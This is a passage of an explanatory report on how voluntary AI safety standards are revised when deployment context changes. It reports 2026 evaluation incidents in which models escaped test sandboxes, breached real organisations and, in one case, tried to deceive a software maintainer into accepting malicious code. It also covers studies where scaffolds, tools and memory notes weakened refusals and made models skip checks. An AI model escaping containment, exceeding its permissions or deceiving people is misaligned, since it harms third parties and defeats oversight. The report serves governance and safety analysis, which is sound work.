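# Renegotiating voluntary AI safety standards when deployment contexts change

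## What voluntary AI safety standards are and why they go out of date

A voluntary AI safety standard is a published rule or agreement on AI safety that a party chose to adopt and can legally leave. A law, a treaty or an enforceable contract term, by contrast, binds a party whether or not it still agrees. Much of today's practice for handling severe risks from the most capable AI systems, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, began as voluntary standards. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed the basic design for company policies on these risks in 2023. By December 2025, twelve developers had published such a policy, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

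Developers write these standards for particular models, users and settings, all of which change, often within months. Somebody then has to decide whether the old terms still fit and, if not, who may change them. The answer depends a good deal on the kind of standard.

### Five kinds of standard

A safety framework is an AI developer's published policy for assessing and responding to severe risks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. For each area, it sets capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability that require further measures. A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes recommendations, which OpenAI's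 leadership can accept or reject under the oversight of a board committee.

In a joint pledge, many companies accept the same text. Sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai, signed one at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. The text, reproduced in the AGORA archive of policy documents as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), commits each signatory to publish its own safety framework, with thresholds for intolerable risk and a process to follow when a model meets them. The pledge deliberately leaves the details to each company.

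A testing agreement has two named parties, a developer and a government. In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed such agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The agreements provided for the institute to have access to major new models before and after release.

A code of practice is more closely tied to the law. The European Union's AI Act binds providers of general-purpose AI models, and the EU's code, published in July 2025, offers them one way to show that they comply. According to the European Commission, providers that sign can rely on the code as evidence of compliance, while others must demonstrate it by other means and may face more requests for information. A signatory can withdraw at any time, but its duties under the Act remain the same.

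Technical standards come from specialist bodies. ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards organisations published in 2023, lists what an organisation needs to manage AI responsibly: policies, assigned roles, risk assessments and internal audits. Outside auditors can certify an organisation against it. It sets no limit on a model's capabilities, so a company could be certified without having a threshold like those OpenAI uses. The other well-known example, the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), offers guidance but no certification.

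One company may be subject to all five at once, and the line between voluntary standards and binding rules is getting harder to draw. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that each violation can carry a fine of up to $1 million, but that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. OpenAI has responded by keeping two documents. It wrote the *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the Californian and European requirements, and it retains the *Preparedness Framework* for its own approach, including practices that go beyond legal requirements.

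### If-then commitments

Most company frameworks rest on a conditional promise that if a model has capability X, the developer will delay release or further development until safeguard Y is in place. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-then commitments for AI risk reduction* (2024) gives the example of a model that can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, say more than 10 percent, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. Under the commitment, the developer may deploy the model only by methods, and in environments, where a determined user would reliably fail to extract the advice. The developer must also store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, where terrorists are highly unlikely to get them. If it can do neither, it should not deploy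 the model or even keep it.

Part of the attraction is political, because people who expect such a capability next year and people who think it will never arrive can sign the same promise. The second group is willing to sign since it expects to do little more than some testing.

Both the "if" and the "then" of the promise depend on the setting as well as the model. On the "if" side, a model that seems to lack a capability in testing may show it when given different prompts, further training or more tools, according to the Carnegie paper. OpenAI therefore treats any single round of capability testing as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use. One version of its Critical threshold for cyberattacks also depends on the setting, because it concerns a "tool-augmented" model that works without human intervention.

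The setting matters even more on the "then" side, because a safeguard is sufficient only for particular users, permissions and monitoring. Stelling and colleagues describe a sound arrangement as one that sets a risk threshold and a control threshold, and analyzes why meeting the control threshold keeps the remaining risk tolerable. That analysis has to assume how the system will be used and what protections exist outside it. In the Carnegie paper's example, tight controls on DNA synthesis could make a biological weapon infeasible even for someone with expert advice.

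In September 2026, a new OpenAI model, Astra, triggered an if-then commitment at the highest level the company has defined. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the model had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. With the right tools and access, it could find unknown security flaws across many well-protected systems, and ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Two days later, OpenAI released the model with what its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly strengthened protections.

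By then OpenAI was revising the framework. It had written in 2025 that it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported the rewrite in August 2026 and noted that much of the existing text dated from 2023. The company already thought that Astra might have reached Critical, so the update was still in progress when the capability was close or present.

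### Deployment context and context drift

An AI system's deployment context is who uses it, in what surroundings and at what scale, and what tools, permissions and safeguards it has. Voluntary standards do address it. Signatories of the Seoul pledge agreed to consider it in their risk assessments. Signatories of the EU code, the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), accept in its safety chapter that assessment should cover the system's architecture, the other software around the model and the computing resources available when it runs, as far as these are reasonably foreseeable.

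Context drift is a change in the deployment context that weakens the assumptions on which a standard or test was agreed. It can happen even if the model doesn't change. Outsiders may publish a better scaffold (software that lets a model plan, use tools and check its own work) or find a new way around the safeguards. For this reason, Stelling and colleagues argue that mitigations may need updating even if capabilities remain constant. The developer may also cause drift by giving the system something new to do.

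The rest of this discussion uses an invented case of this second sort. A developer sells a coding assistant. A programmer describes a task, the assistant proposes an edit or a command, and nothing runs until the programmer confirms it. The developer tested and approved the assistant in that form, and now wants to sell the same model as an agent. A customer would assign a task in the evening, and the agent would work alone overnight, with internet access, and deliver finished software in the morning.

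OpenAI's framework lists the kinds of claim that can support a finding that a model will not cause severe harm of its own accord. One is that human and automated oversight catches harmful actions before they take effect. Another is that the model cannot do the harm because its permissions are restricted and it lacks the necessary outside access. The developer could rely on both when it approved the original assistant. For the overnight agent, the first claim is much weaker because no person sees a step before it runs, and internet access undermines much of the second. The developer would now need evidence that the model is not capable of serious damage alone, that it reliably follows instructions and avoids harm, or that automated monitors can replace the programmer's oversight. Any of these might be true, but the developer did not need to establish them when it approved the assistant.

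Its capability results may still apply if it tested the model from the start with the best tools available, including internet access, but the finding about safeguards cannot be reused because it depended on a person who is no longer there.

### Revision, renegotiation and reinterpretation

In this report, "renegotiation" means a change to a safety standard's terms that needs the consent of at least two parties, though people often use the word for any change to a standard. A unilateral revision is a change that one party makes to its own standard without needing anyone else's consent. Reinterpretation changes what people take a standard to cover or require without changing its text.

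The coding agent could reach the market by any of these routes. Suppose the developer's framework contains the sentence "a human oversees every action that the system takes". The developer could replace it with a rule about automated monitoring, which would be a unilateral revision. If the sentence were in a testing agreement with a government, the developer would need the government's consent to change it. Or the developer could decide that an engineer who reads the logs each morning "oversees" the previous night's actions. The wording would then stay the same, so an outsider comparing versions of the document would find no change.

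| Standard | Unilateral revision | Renegotiation | Reinterpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The company | Does not arise, as there is only one party | The company, often through an internal safety group |
| Joint pledge | Each company, for its own way of meeting the pledge | The signatories together, for the common text | Each signatory for itself |
| Testing agreement | Neither side | Developer and government | Both sides, in their working practice |
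| Code of practice | No signatory, though each may withdraw | The EU's AI Office offers an updated text and each signatory decides whether to sign | The AI Office, through guidance |
| Technical standard | NIST, for its own framework | National members of ISO and IEC, for ISO/IEC 42001 | Users and auditors |

Companies have different procedures for revising their standards unilaterally. In the versions that METR compared, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. At G42, a developer based in Abu Dhabi, a governance board proposes changes and an executive committee approves them. These procedures slow changes down and identify who proposed and approved them, but they don't give anyone outside the company a veto.

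Reinterpretation usually takes less effort than either alternative, and vague wording makes it easier. OpenAI's framework applies again when a "significant" change in deployment conditions means that the existing reports are no longer "reasonably applicable", and in unclear cases the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the framework covers a model. Someone has to make these decisions, because a text that tried to foresee them all would be unusable. But the group could settle the question of the overnight agent by finding that the change was not significant.

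Two more terms apply to all these routes. Re-scoping means changing what a standard covers. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework, to handle it through other policies, and moved nuclear and radiological risks from the categories it tracks to those it only researches. Re-approval is a new decision, by whoever has the authority, that a revised standard is acceptable or that a system still meets the standard. The developer of the coding agent may need both decisions, and neither can substitute for the other, because a board can endorse a sensible new rule on automated monitoring without anyone having checked that this agent's monitors work.

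Voluntary AI safety standards need revising because they don't last. The Carnegie paper warned in 2024 that many of the tests and safeguards then in favour could look ill-conceived within another year or two, and recommended treating the work as prototyping. Anthropic's policy went from version 1.0 in September 2023 to version 3.4 in July 2026, with a substantial rewrite in February 2026. A standard that cannot change stops protecting anyone once its assumptions fail, and it may keep taking up effort that would do more good elsewhere.

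Yet a standard doesn't bind a company that can change it at will. An if-then commitment is useful because outsiders can use it to predict what a company will do when following through is difficult. They can predict very little if the company can edit the "then" at that moment. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened between versions without clear justification. They also found that outsiders cannot easily tell a legitimate adaptation from a retreat when a company publishes no log of changes and reasons. They graded only documents, so their results don't show whether practice inside the companies weakened as well.

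The Seoul signatories dealt with the problem through disclosure. Under their pledge, a company may change its approach if it tells the public and explains why, but the pledge does not appoint anyone to judge whether the reasons are good.

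## Checking whether the standard still fits the use

Someone has to notice that a standard no longer fits before anyone can justify changing it. The standard's text alone is a poor guide, because many of the assumptions behind a safety finding are in test reports, settings files, or the memories of the people who ran the tests. A more reliable method is to write down the deployment context that the standard assumed and compare it line by line with the present one.

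### The operational design domain

Makers of automated vehicles already keep such a record. SAE International, the engineering body behind the widely used levels of driving automation, calls it the operational design domain. It describes the conditions the maker designed the driving system for, such as road types, speeds, weather and time of day. A driverless taxi's domain might be the mapped streets of one city, at up to 45 miles an hour, in any weather short of heavy snow. The company's safety evidence applies inside those limits. To add motorways, the company needs evidence about motorways, even if the software stays the same.

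During a journey, a highly automated vehicle also has to detect when it is about to leave its domain, and then either hand over to a driver who is ready or stop safely.

AI developers have no agreed list of conditions like this, and an AI model is poorly equipped to detect when it is being used outside them. Unlike a car, which can measure its speed and sense snow, a coding model may have no information about whether anyone still reads its output. People have to check whether the use still fits the conditions, and preferably not the people who want to launch the new use.

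### Comparing the coding assistant with the overnight agent

A usable record for an AI system has at least seven items: model version, tools and permissions, users, human supervision, safeguards, surroundings and scale. For each item, the reviewer writes down what the standard or test assumed, what is true now, and the evidence. Information about present use should come from logs and live settings, since a product plan describes only what its author intended. If nobody knows the answer for an item, the reviewer should treat that item as changed.

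The table does this for the coding assistant and the overnight agent. It adds one feature, notes that the agent keeps between sessions so that customers don't have to repeat their instructions.

| | Approved assistant | Overnight agent | Effect on the safety finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | The release that the developer tested | The same release | None |
| Tools and permissions | Proposes edits and commands in one project | Runs commands, installs software, uses the internet, keeps notes | Restricted access no longer limits the harm |
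| Users | Programmers who can read the code | Customers who may look only at the result | Fewer people can spot a bad step |
| Human supervision | A person confirms every step | A person sees the result in the morning | Nobody can stop a step before it runs |
| Safeguards | Confirmation, and a filter for harmful requests | The filter | The filter carries a load that nobody tested |
| Surroundings | A copy of the code on the programmer's computer | The internet, outside software and real accounts | A mistake can reach third parties |
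| Scale | About 20 steps in a session | About 200 steps a night | A rare failure becomes a likely one |

Only the model version is the same. A company that reviews its safety findings only when it releases a new model would miss all of the changes.

The lines also interact. Internet access may be tolerable while a programmer confirms each step, and unattended work may be tolerable in a sealed copy of the project. If two product teams each get one of these changes approved, the result could be a combination that nobody has reviewed. The left-hand column should therefore always describe the last context that somebody approved as a whole. If reviewers compare each change only with the one before it, changes that each look small can add up to a large one.

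### What a clean test record supports

The scale line is the easiest to underestimate. Suppose the developer tested 3,000 steps and saw no failures. If each step fails independently with probability p, the chance of n steps without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent for n = 3,000. With any higher failure rate, a test of that length would show no failures less than one time in twenty.

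Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 3,000 steps, the bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1 percent per step. The true rate may be far lower, but the test can't show that it is.

A failure rate of 0.1 percent per step might be small enough for a programmer who confirms 20 steps and would catch some of the bad ones. But over 200 steps, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18 percent. The developer's clean record is therefore compatible with an agent that does something wrong on nearly one night in five.

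The steps of a single night may not be independent, since they share a task, a codebase and any early mistake. The developer can avoid making any assumption about the steps within a night by counting nights instead. The 3,000 steps amount to only 15 nights of 200 steps, and 15 nights without a failure give an upper bound of about 18 percent on the chance of failure per night.

The developer would need about 300,000 failure-free trials to lower the bound to 1 in 100,000 per step. The bound for a whole night would then be about 0.2 percent. With 1,000 customers running the agent every night, this bound still allows two failures a night.

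These figures hold only if the trials resemble real use. Another 300,000 trials of the assistant that asks for confirmation would give a very precise estimate for that assistant but would not measure the overnight agent. No formula converts the assistant's estimate into one for the agent, so finding the size of the gap requires an experiment.

### The same model with different equipment

Several recent studies kept a model fixed and changed the scaffold, or harness, around it. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) tested four GPT models with and without five scaffolds built for scientific work. They used the same 50 requests for ways to make a chemical more harmful in both conditions. They tried each request three times and counted it as a success for the attacker if any answer helped.

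GPT-5.2 complied with 2 percent of the plainly worded requests on its own, and with 20, 24 and 72 percent in three of the scaffolds. A fourth scaffold did not increase compliance in any of the models. The changes were larger when an automated attacker kept rewording its request in response to the answers. GPT-5.5 then complied with 2 percent of requests on its own and with 38 to 60 percent inside the scaffolds. Some combinations of model and scaffold were safer than the model alone, and one scaffold reduced all four models' compliance with requests phrased in the past tense. Lee and colleagues don't yet know which parts of a scaffold cause the change. Another AI model graded the answers, and no experts assessed the chemistry, so the results are a better measure of willingness to help than of danger.

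Access to tools can weaken refusals in other fields too. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested five openly available models on matched requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. Each model received a harmful request first as plain chat and then with tools that could carry it out, such as one for changing a student's grade. Between 10 and 52 percent of the requests that a model had refused in chat led to unsafe tool use. With explicit safety reminders in the model's instructions, unsafe tool use fell from 63 to 39 percent for one model and from 25 to 3 percent for another. The prompts with tools also named the tools to use, so the wording may explain some of the gap between chat and tool use. For models that handle images as well as text, *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) reports a smaller effect, with failures to refuse rising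 by an average of 5.7 percentage points.

Memory is the change closest to the coding agent's case. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) gave Claude models 20 minor coding chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When the model asked for confirmation, the user told it to stop asking. The model could also write a note for future sessions. The researchers then loaded these notes into fresh sessions with 300 simulated high-stakes tasks, each with a problem the model could find by asking the user or making a simple check.

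Without notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 skipped the necessary check less than 1 percent of the time. With notes, Sonnet skipped it in 66 to 81 percent of cases, depending on the type of task, and Opus in 35 to 58 percent. The notes came only from coding, but they had a similar effect on everyday tasks. Part of the problem was that 93 percent of the notes recorded broader permission than the user had given. But the breadth of a note did not consistently predict how the model would behave, so developers could not rely on reading the notes to predict it.

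These results show that the supervision line of the record can change without the developer deciding to change it. If a customer tells the agent not to ask about a trivial file, the agent may fail to ask about something important weeks later. The percentages don't measure how much ordinary work would go wrong, because each of these tasks contained a hidden problem.

The design of the memory also matters, though it isn't obvious which design is safer. Liang and colleagues usually found more harm from a model's condensed notes than from full transcripts of the same sessions. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026), which studied harmless personal memories in chat assistants, found that safety fell most in systems that store detailed memories and less in systems that store abstract ones.

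*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) provides the best evidence against treating every change of scaffold as alarming. It reports a preregistered study with 60,112 scored evaluations of six leading models. Two of the three scaffolds changed average safety scores by less than 2 percentage points. The third, which splits a question into pieces for separate calls to the model, lowered them by 7.3 points. Some of that drop is probably a measurement effect, because splitting removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions, and question format alone can move a score by 5 to 20 points. Overall, the choice of benchmark explained about 33 times as much of the variation in results as the choice of scaffold.

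Gringras tested answers to questions about bias, truthfulness, flattery and excessive refusal. He did not test harmful actions, which may explain why his averages changed less than those of Lee and colleagues. His averages also obscure large differences between models. On one test for flattery, the scaffold that splits questions made Claude Opus 4.6 score 16.8 points worse and Llama 4 score 18.8 points better. He concludes that developers need to test each configuration, as do Lee and colleagues, whose results are much more alarming.

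A developer can't avoid this work by choosing the model that scores best when tested on its own. *HarnessRisk* (2026) compared 14 combinations of model and scaffold and found that the models' safety ranking could change substantially from one scaffold to another. Choosing a model for its competence doesn't help much either. In *V³AST-Bench* (2026), two models in the same scaffold each completed 97.2 percent of ordinary coding tasks, but the rates at which attacks on them succeeded differed by 39.3 percentage points.

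### Tests that reached real systems

Developers can also be wrong about the context of a test while it is running. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed that their models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. These tests measure how well a model can attack computers, and testers often switch off the public version's safeguards to see the model's full ability. This is safe only if the testers are right about the test environment.

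Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a factual error in the prompt, which told Anthropic's models that they were in a simulation without internet access. Irregular, the outside firm that ran the test environment, had left internet access open, and the two companies had misunderstood each other about it. Anthropic checked 141,006 test runs and found six, across three incidents, in which a model had entered a real organisation's systems. It later found a fourth incident.

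Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. A reviewer who read 3,000 of those runs, chosen at random, would have had about an 88 percent chance of finding none of the six. Before the incidents, Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of its test transcripts, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

Google's incidents happened in May, also in tests that Irregular ran. Irregular had not meant the model to have internet access, and the fictional company the model was supposed to attack shared its name with a real one. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) cites an unnamed source who said that Irregular and the AI companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. Each side had its own idea of the test environment, and they had no shared record that would have exposed the difference.

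OpenAI had tested the sandbox, a sealed computing environment, in which its models worked. But the sandbox depended on an internal software service that could reach the internet, and in July the models used previously unknown flaws in that service to get out. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also acknowledges that the monitoring it used for much of its other work did not cover the tests in which this happened.

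OpenAI later measured how often a model attacked infrastructure in the same kind of test, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the public ChatGPT product's scaffold and instructions. This is reassuring for ChatGPT's users, but it also means that a good safety record in ChatGPT would have been very weak evidence of how safely the same model would behave in OpenAI's own test environment.

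The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, made a different mistake. It deliberately gave the models internet access so they could download tools, and did not expect them to use it against real people. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, models took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, including an attempt to get malicious code into a public software project by deceiving its maintainer. AISI found no resulting harm. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier generations of models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. AISI was right about the surroundings in which the models ran, but the model version had changed.

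The organisations differed on how far to blame the models. Google did not consider its incidents misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions), because the model stopped once it recognised that it had entered real systems. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* adds that Google saw no need to disclose the incidents publicly, because the companies had suffered no harm. OpenAI blamed both the models' behaviour and its own safeguards, and was rewriting its framework within weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*.

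In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, largely because the models had written in their reasoning that the targets were simulated. By September, it thought it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote. It had rerun Mythos 5 from points within the incident with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged more often that it might do harm but largely carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning and recklessness in the models.

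Anthropic's reruns are also relevant to Google's argument. One of Anthropic's models had stopped after recognising a real target, which looked like good behaviour in July. When Anthropic reran the model from earlier points, it continued the attack in most cases, so a single run in which a model stops is weak evidence that it will stop next time.

For the overnight agent, the lesson is to check the surroundings line directly and repeatedly. Anthropic now asks partners that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to verify the configuration before every evaluation. It also asks them to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims that the model has no access. The same advice would improve many standards, because an instruction still applies after a change in context has made a description false.

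### Signs that drift has gone unnoticed

A full comparison takes time, and most organisations will do one only occasionally. Between comparisons, some signs suggest that a standard no longer fits the use.

Repeated exceptions are among the clearest signs that a standard no longer fits the use. If the developer of the coding assistant waives the confirmation step for thirty trusted customers, one at a time, it ends up with a product that nobody has approved. Something similar happened in security testing, where AISI notes that open internet access and disabled safeguards had been common practice for advanced models. Each test departed from the conditions in which the public uses a model, and together the tests formed a deployment context of their own, with powerful models, few safeguards and many thousands of runs. Anthropic had spent months strengthening its internal security that spring,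 and concluded afterwards that the work had not covered evaluations, especially those run by outside firms.

Another sign of poor fit is that the standard never mentions the use. A reviewer can search the assistant's standard for words such as "unattended", "memory" or "internet". If none appears, the standard may cover the overnight agent only by accident. In September 2026, six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House under which they should ensure their models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways. Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that this wording followed the disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI.

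Warnings that people dismissed or didn't act on also deserve attention. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw agents exchanging messages without permission and reaching the internet. When the company dealt with a related security problem on 5 July, the leaders responsible did not know how significant those messages were, and the tests resumed. At Anthropic, automated monitors flagged flawed training environments, but human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the flags as false alarms. A reviewer who rejects the same kind of alert every week may be right each time, or may be relying on an outdated idea of normal use.

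Close calls can reveal a safeguard that nobody wrote down. In the AISI incident, the malicious code failed because a volunteer caught it in review, and AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. If the overnight agent's worst mistakes are discovered only because one customer happens to read the logs at breakfast, the record should list that customer as one of the system's safeguards.

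## Deciding when a change is big enough to reopen the standard

A trigger is an event, date or measurement that obliges a party to review a standard or an assessment. Without one, nobody has to reopen a standard, even if they notice that it no longer fits. Developers mostly rely on four kinds of trigger: dates, measured capabilities, changes of use and incidents.

A trigger can reopen either the standard itself or the finding that one system meets it, and the EU code of practice covers both cases. Under its safety chapter, each signatory must assess its whole framework at least every twelve months, and earlier if it has grounds to think that the framework is no longer adequate or that staff aren't following it. A signatory must also update its report on a model when the case for accepting that model's risks has weakened materially, for example because people now use the model differently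 or build it into other systems. It can do this without changing the framework.

### Dates and measurements

Scheduled reviews help because nobody has to notice a change first. Google DeepMind reviews its Frontier Safety Framework yearly, which should catch slow drift that no single event would reveal. The company doesn't always wait a year to make changes. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced the third version in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025, and seven months later the company added lower warning levels to spot less extreme risks sooner.

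A fixed interval covers more change when progress speeds up. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an example using effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the rate of progress would fit two years' growth into one, for an 81-fold increase. A yearly review would then come after 81-fold growth instead of ninefold. A review triggered by a fourfold increase would come after about seven and a half months at the normal rate (log 4 / log 9 = 0.63 years) and after less than four months at double the rate.

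Anthropic has used both time-based and change-based triggers. Its first policy required tests every three months. In October 2024, it changed the interval to a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements from further training, whichever came first. In its public log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) says that its last round of tests under the old rule finished three days late because the teams were improving their methods. The company also found that the three-month deadline favoured frequent tests over thorough ones. People usually get around a fixed deadline, intentionally or not, by holding the review on time but doing it badly.

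Anthropic's current policy requires a risk report every three to six months. It also requires a separate analysis when the company releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed, or finds that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of serious misalignment or automated research than any it has analysed. In the second case, the company has 30 days to publish. Comparing a new model with the last one analysed, rather than the last one released, stops a series of small capability increases from escaping review. But a system card, the safety document that accompanies a release, counts as public analysis, so a company with this rule could raise the baseline at every launch.

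Exceptions can also weaken a scheduled review. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies that follow the EU code, calls for a full reassessment of a developer's most capable model every six months. It makes an exception if the developer will launch a more capable model within a month. This avoids duplicated work, but a developer whose launch was repeatedly delayed could keep using the exception.

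A trigger based on test results is only as reliable as the tests. In its 2024 review, Anthropic found that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, though it thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. A developer that wanted to stay below a threshold could omit the same techniques on purpose, and outsiders who saw only the scores could not tell the difference. Anthropic's first policy also called for a sixfold safety buffer between tested models and the threshold, but the company could not predict such a buffer with confidence using its methods.

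Tests also become less useful over time. OpenAI's Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model turns known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model's training data had included the problems, so it built another version from 20 more recent flaws. It also had experts test the model against a hardened browser and operating system before concluding that Astra had reached the Critical threshold.

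How soon a trigger fires depends heavily on the standard of proof. On 7 August 2026, more than three weeks before that conclusion, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company "cannot rule out" Critical capabilities in Astra. OpenAI paused any internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. A trigger that required proof would not have fired until September. A trigger that fires when a company can't rule out a capability will cause more false alarms, but it is harder to avoid by testing less, because poor testing can't rule out much.

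### Changes of use and incidents

A change-of-use trigger is set off by the new use itself, so it can apply before launch even if the model is unchanged. Under METR's draft, the developer runs quick tests "before granting the model new tools and other abilities", before giving more teams access, and before the model runs significant internal operations. A material change in the model's "affordances", meaning what its surroundings allow it to do, then requires a full reassessment. The draft's examples of affordances include tools, a lack of oversight and the number of users. Anthropic's narrower rule requires its risk reports to cover any internal model that it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

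The word "material" is the weak point. The people who decide whether a change is material often have a launch date to meet, and they can split a large change into several that each look minor. They may also not know about a change, such as when a customer connects the coding assistant to a payroll system or use grows tenfold over a year without any launch.

Incidents are harder to dismiss, because they show that an assumption was wrong. Under the EU code, serious incidents and near misses are among the grounds for assessing a framework early, even when they involve another developer's similar model. The 2026 testing incidents show why other developers' incidents should count. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic announced that its own models had breached real systems, Axios reports. A rule limited to a company's own known incidents would not have prompted Anthropic to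 look.

A trigger based on incidents reopens the standard only after something has gone wrong, though counting near misses helps. It also rewards developers for keeping few logs, since they will record few incidents. When an incident is recorded, the developer can blame a contractor or a faulty test environment and decide that the standard was not at fault.

### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

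Anthropic has repeatedly redefined its trigger for AI that automates AI research, which shows how hard it is to put a measured trigger into words. The company treats this capability as especially serious because faster research could bring every other dangerous capability sooner.

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research capability in October 2024 and split it in two in March 2025. The lower level was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research, and the higher was the ability to accelerate AI progress dramatically. Once a model crossed the lower level, the company had to identify the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had reduced them.

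On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the lower level. It added that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. It still published a report on the model's sabotage risk, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Anthropic therefore treated Opus 4.6 almost as it would have had to if the model had crossed that level.

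Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. The new threshold would be met if AI could compress two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. The current policy has no threshold for entry-level work.

The consequences of crossing a threshold also changed. Under the old policy, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company had to stop training if a model reached a certain threshold, unless it could be certain of safety. Under the new policy, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, crossing the automated research threshold commits Anthropic to pursue the relevant goals in its published safety roadmap. The measures listed for this threshold include ambitious security projects, logs of all critical AI development work and at least one outside review of the company's risk reports.

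Readers soon noticed that "doubling the rate of progress" could mean either that AI capabilities improve twice as fast or that each researcher gets twice as much done. The second would probably happen first, because doubling the work researchers do doesn't necessarily double the rate at which capabilities improve. In April, Anthropic chose the first meaning. In its public log, it described this as a clarification that did not significantly change the substance, but in the policy's own changelog it acknowledged "some substantive changes" to match the original intent.

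In July, Anthropic considered another case, in which effective compute would grow only fourfold next year without AI tools, because other sources of progress are running out, but AI keeps growth at its usual ninefold. AI would then be responsible for much of the progress, but progress would not be speeding up. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, which is meant to mark the start of dramatic self-reinforcing improvement.

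The July text gives two ways to meet the threshold. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that the company observes or expects faster progress, and automation plausibly explains much of the increase. The faster rate must be double both the rate the company would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it sustained, over at least three generations of models, without significant help from AI.

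By early November, Anthropic had warned in an amended securities filing for its planned share sale that it might "imminently" meet this definition, the commentator Mowshowitz reported in *AI #193*. In another amendment on 10 November, Anthropic declared the threshold met. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

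Five days earlier, METR had published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. With access to internal data, it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the increase to AI's help with research.

METR's estimate and Anthropic's threshold use different measures, so the estimate doesn't show that the threshold had already been met, though it may appear to. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, while the threshold concerns overall capabilities, which may improve more slowly. The baselines also differ. If AI was already speeding up research in 2025, METR's comparison understates the increase over a period without AI assistance. Outsiders can't determine whether the threshold was met, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence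 that METR found most informative.

The declaration also raises a problem with the policy's wording. The policy requires outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, which it defines as one that crosses this threshold. But what Anthropic found in November was about its rate of progress, not about any one model, so somebody at the company has to decide which models now count as highly capable.

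### Learning and avoidance

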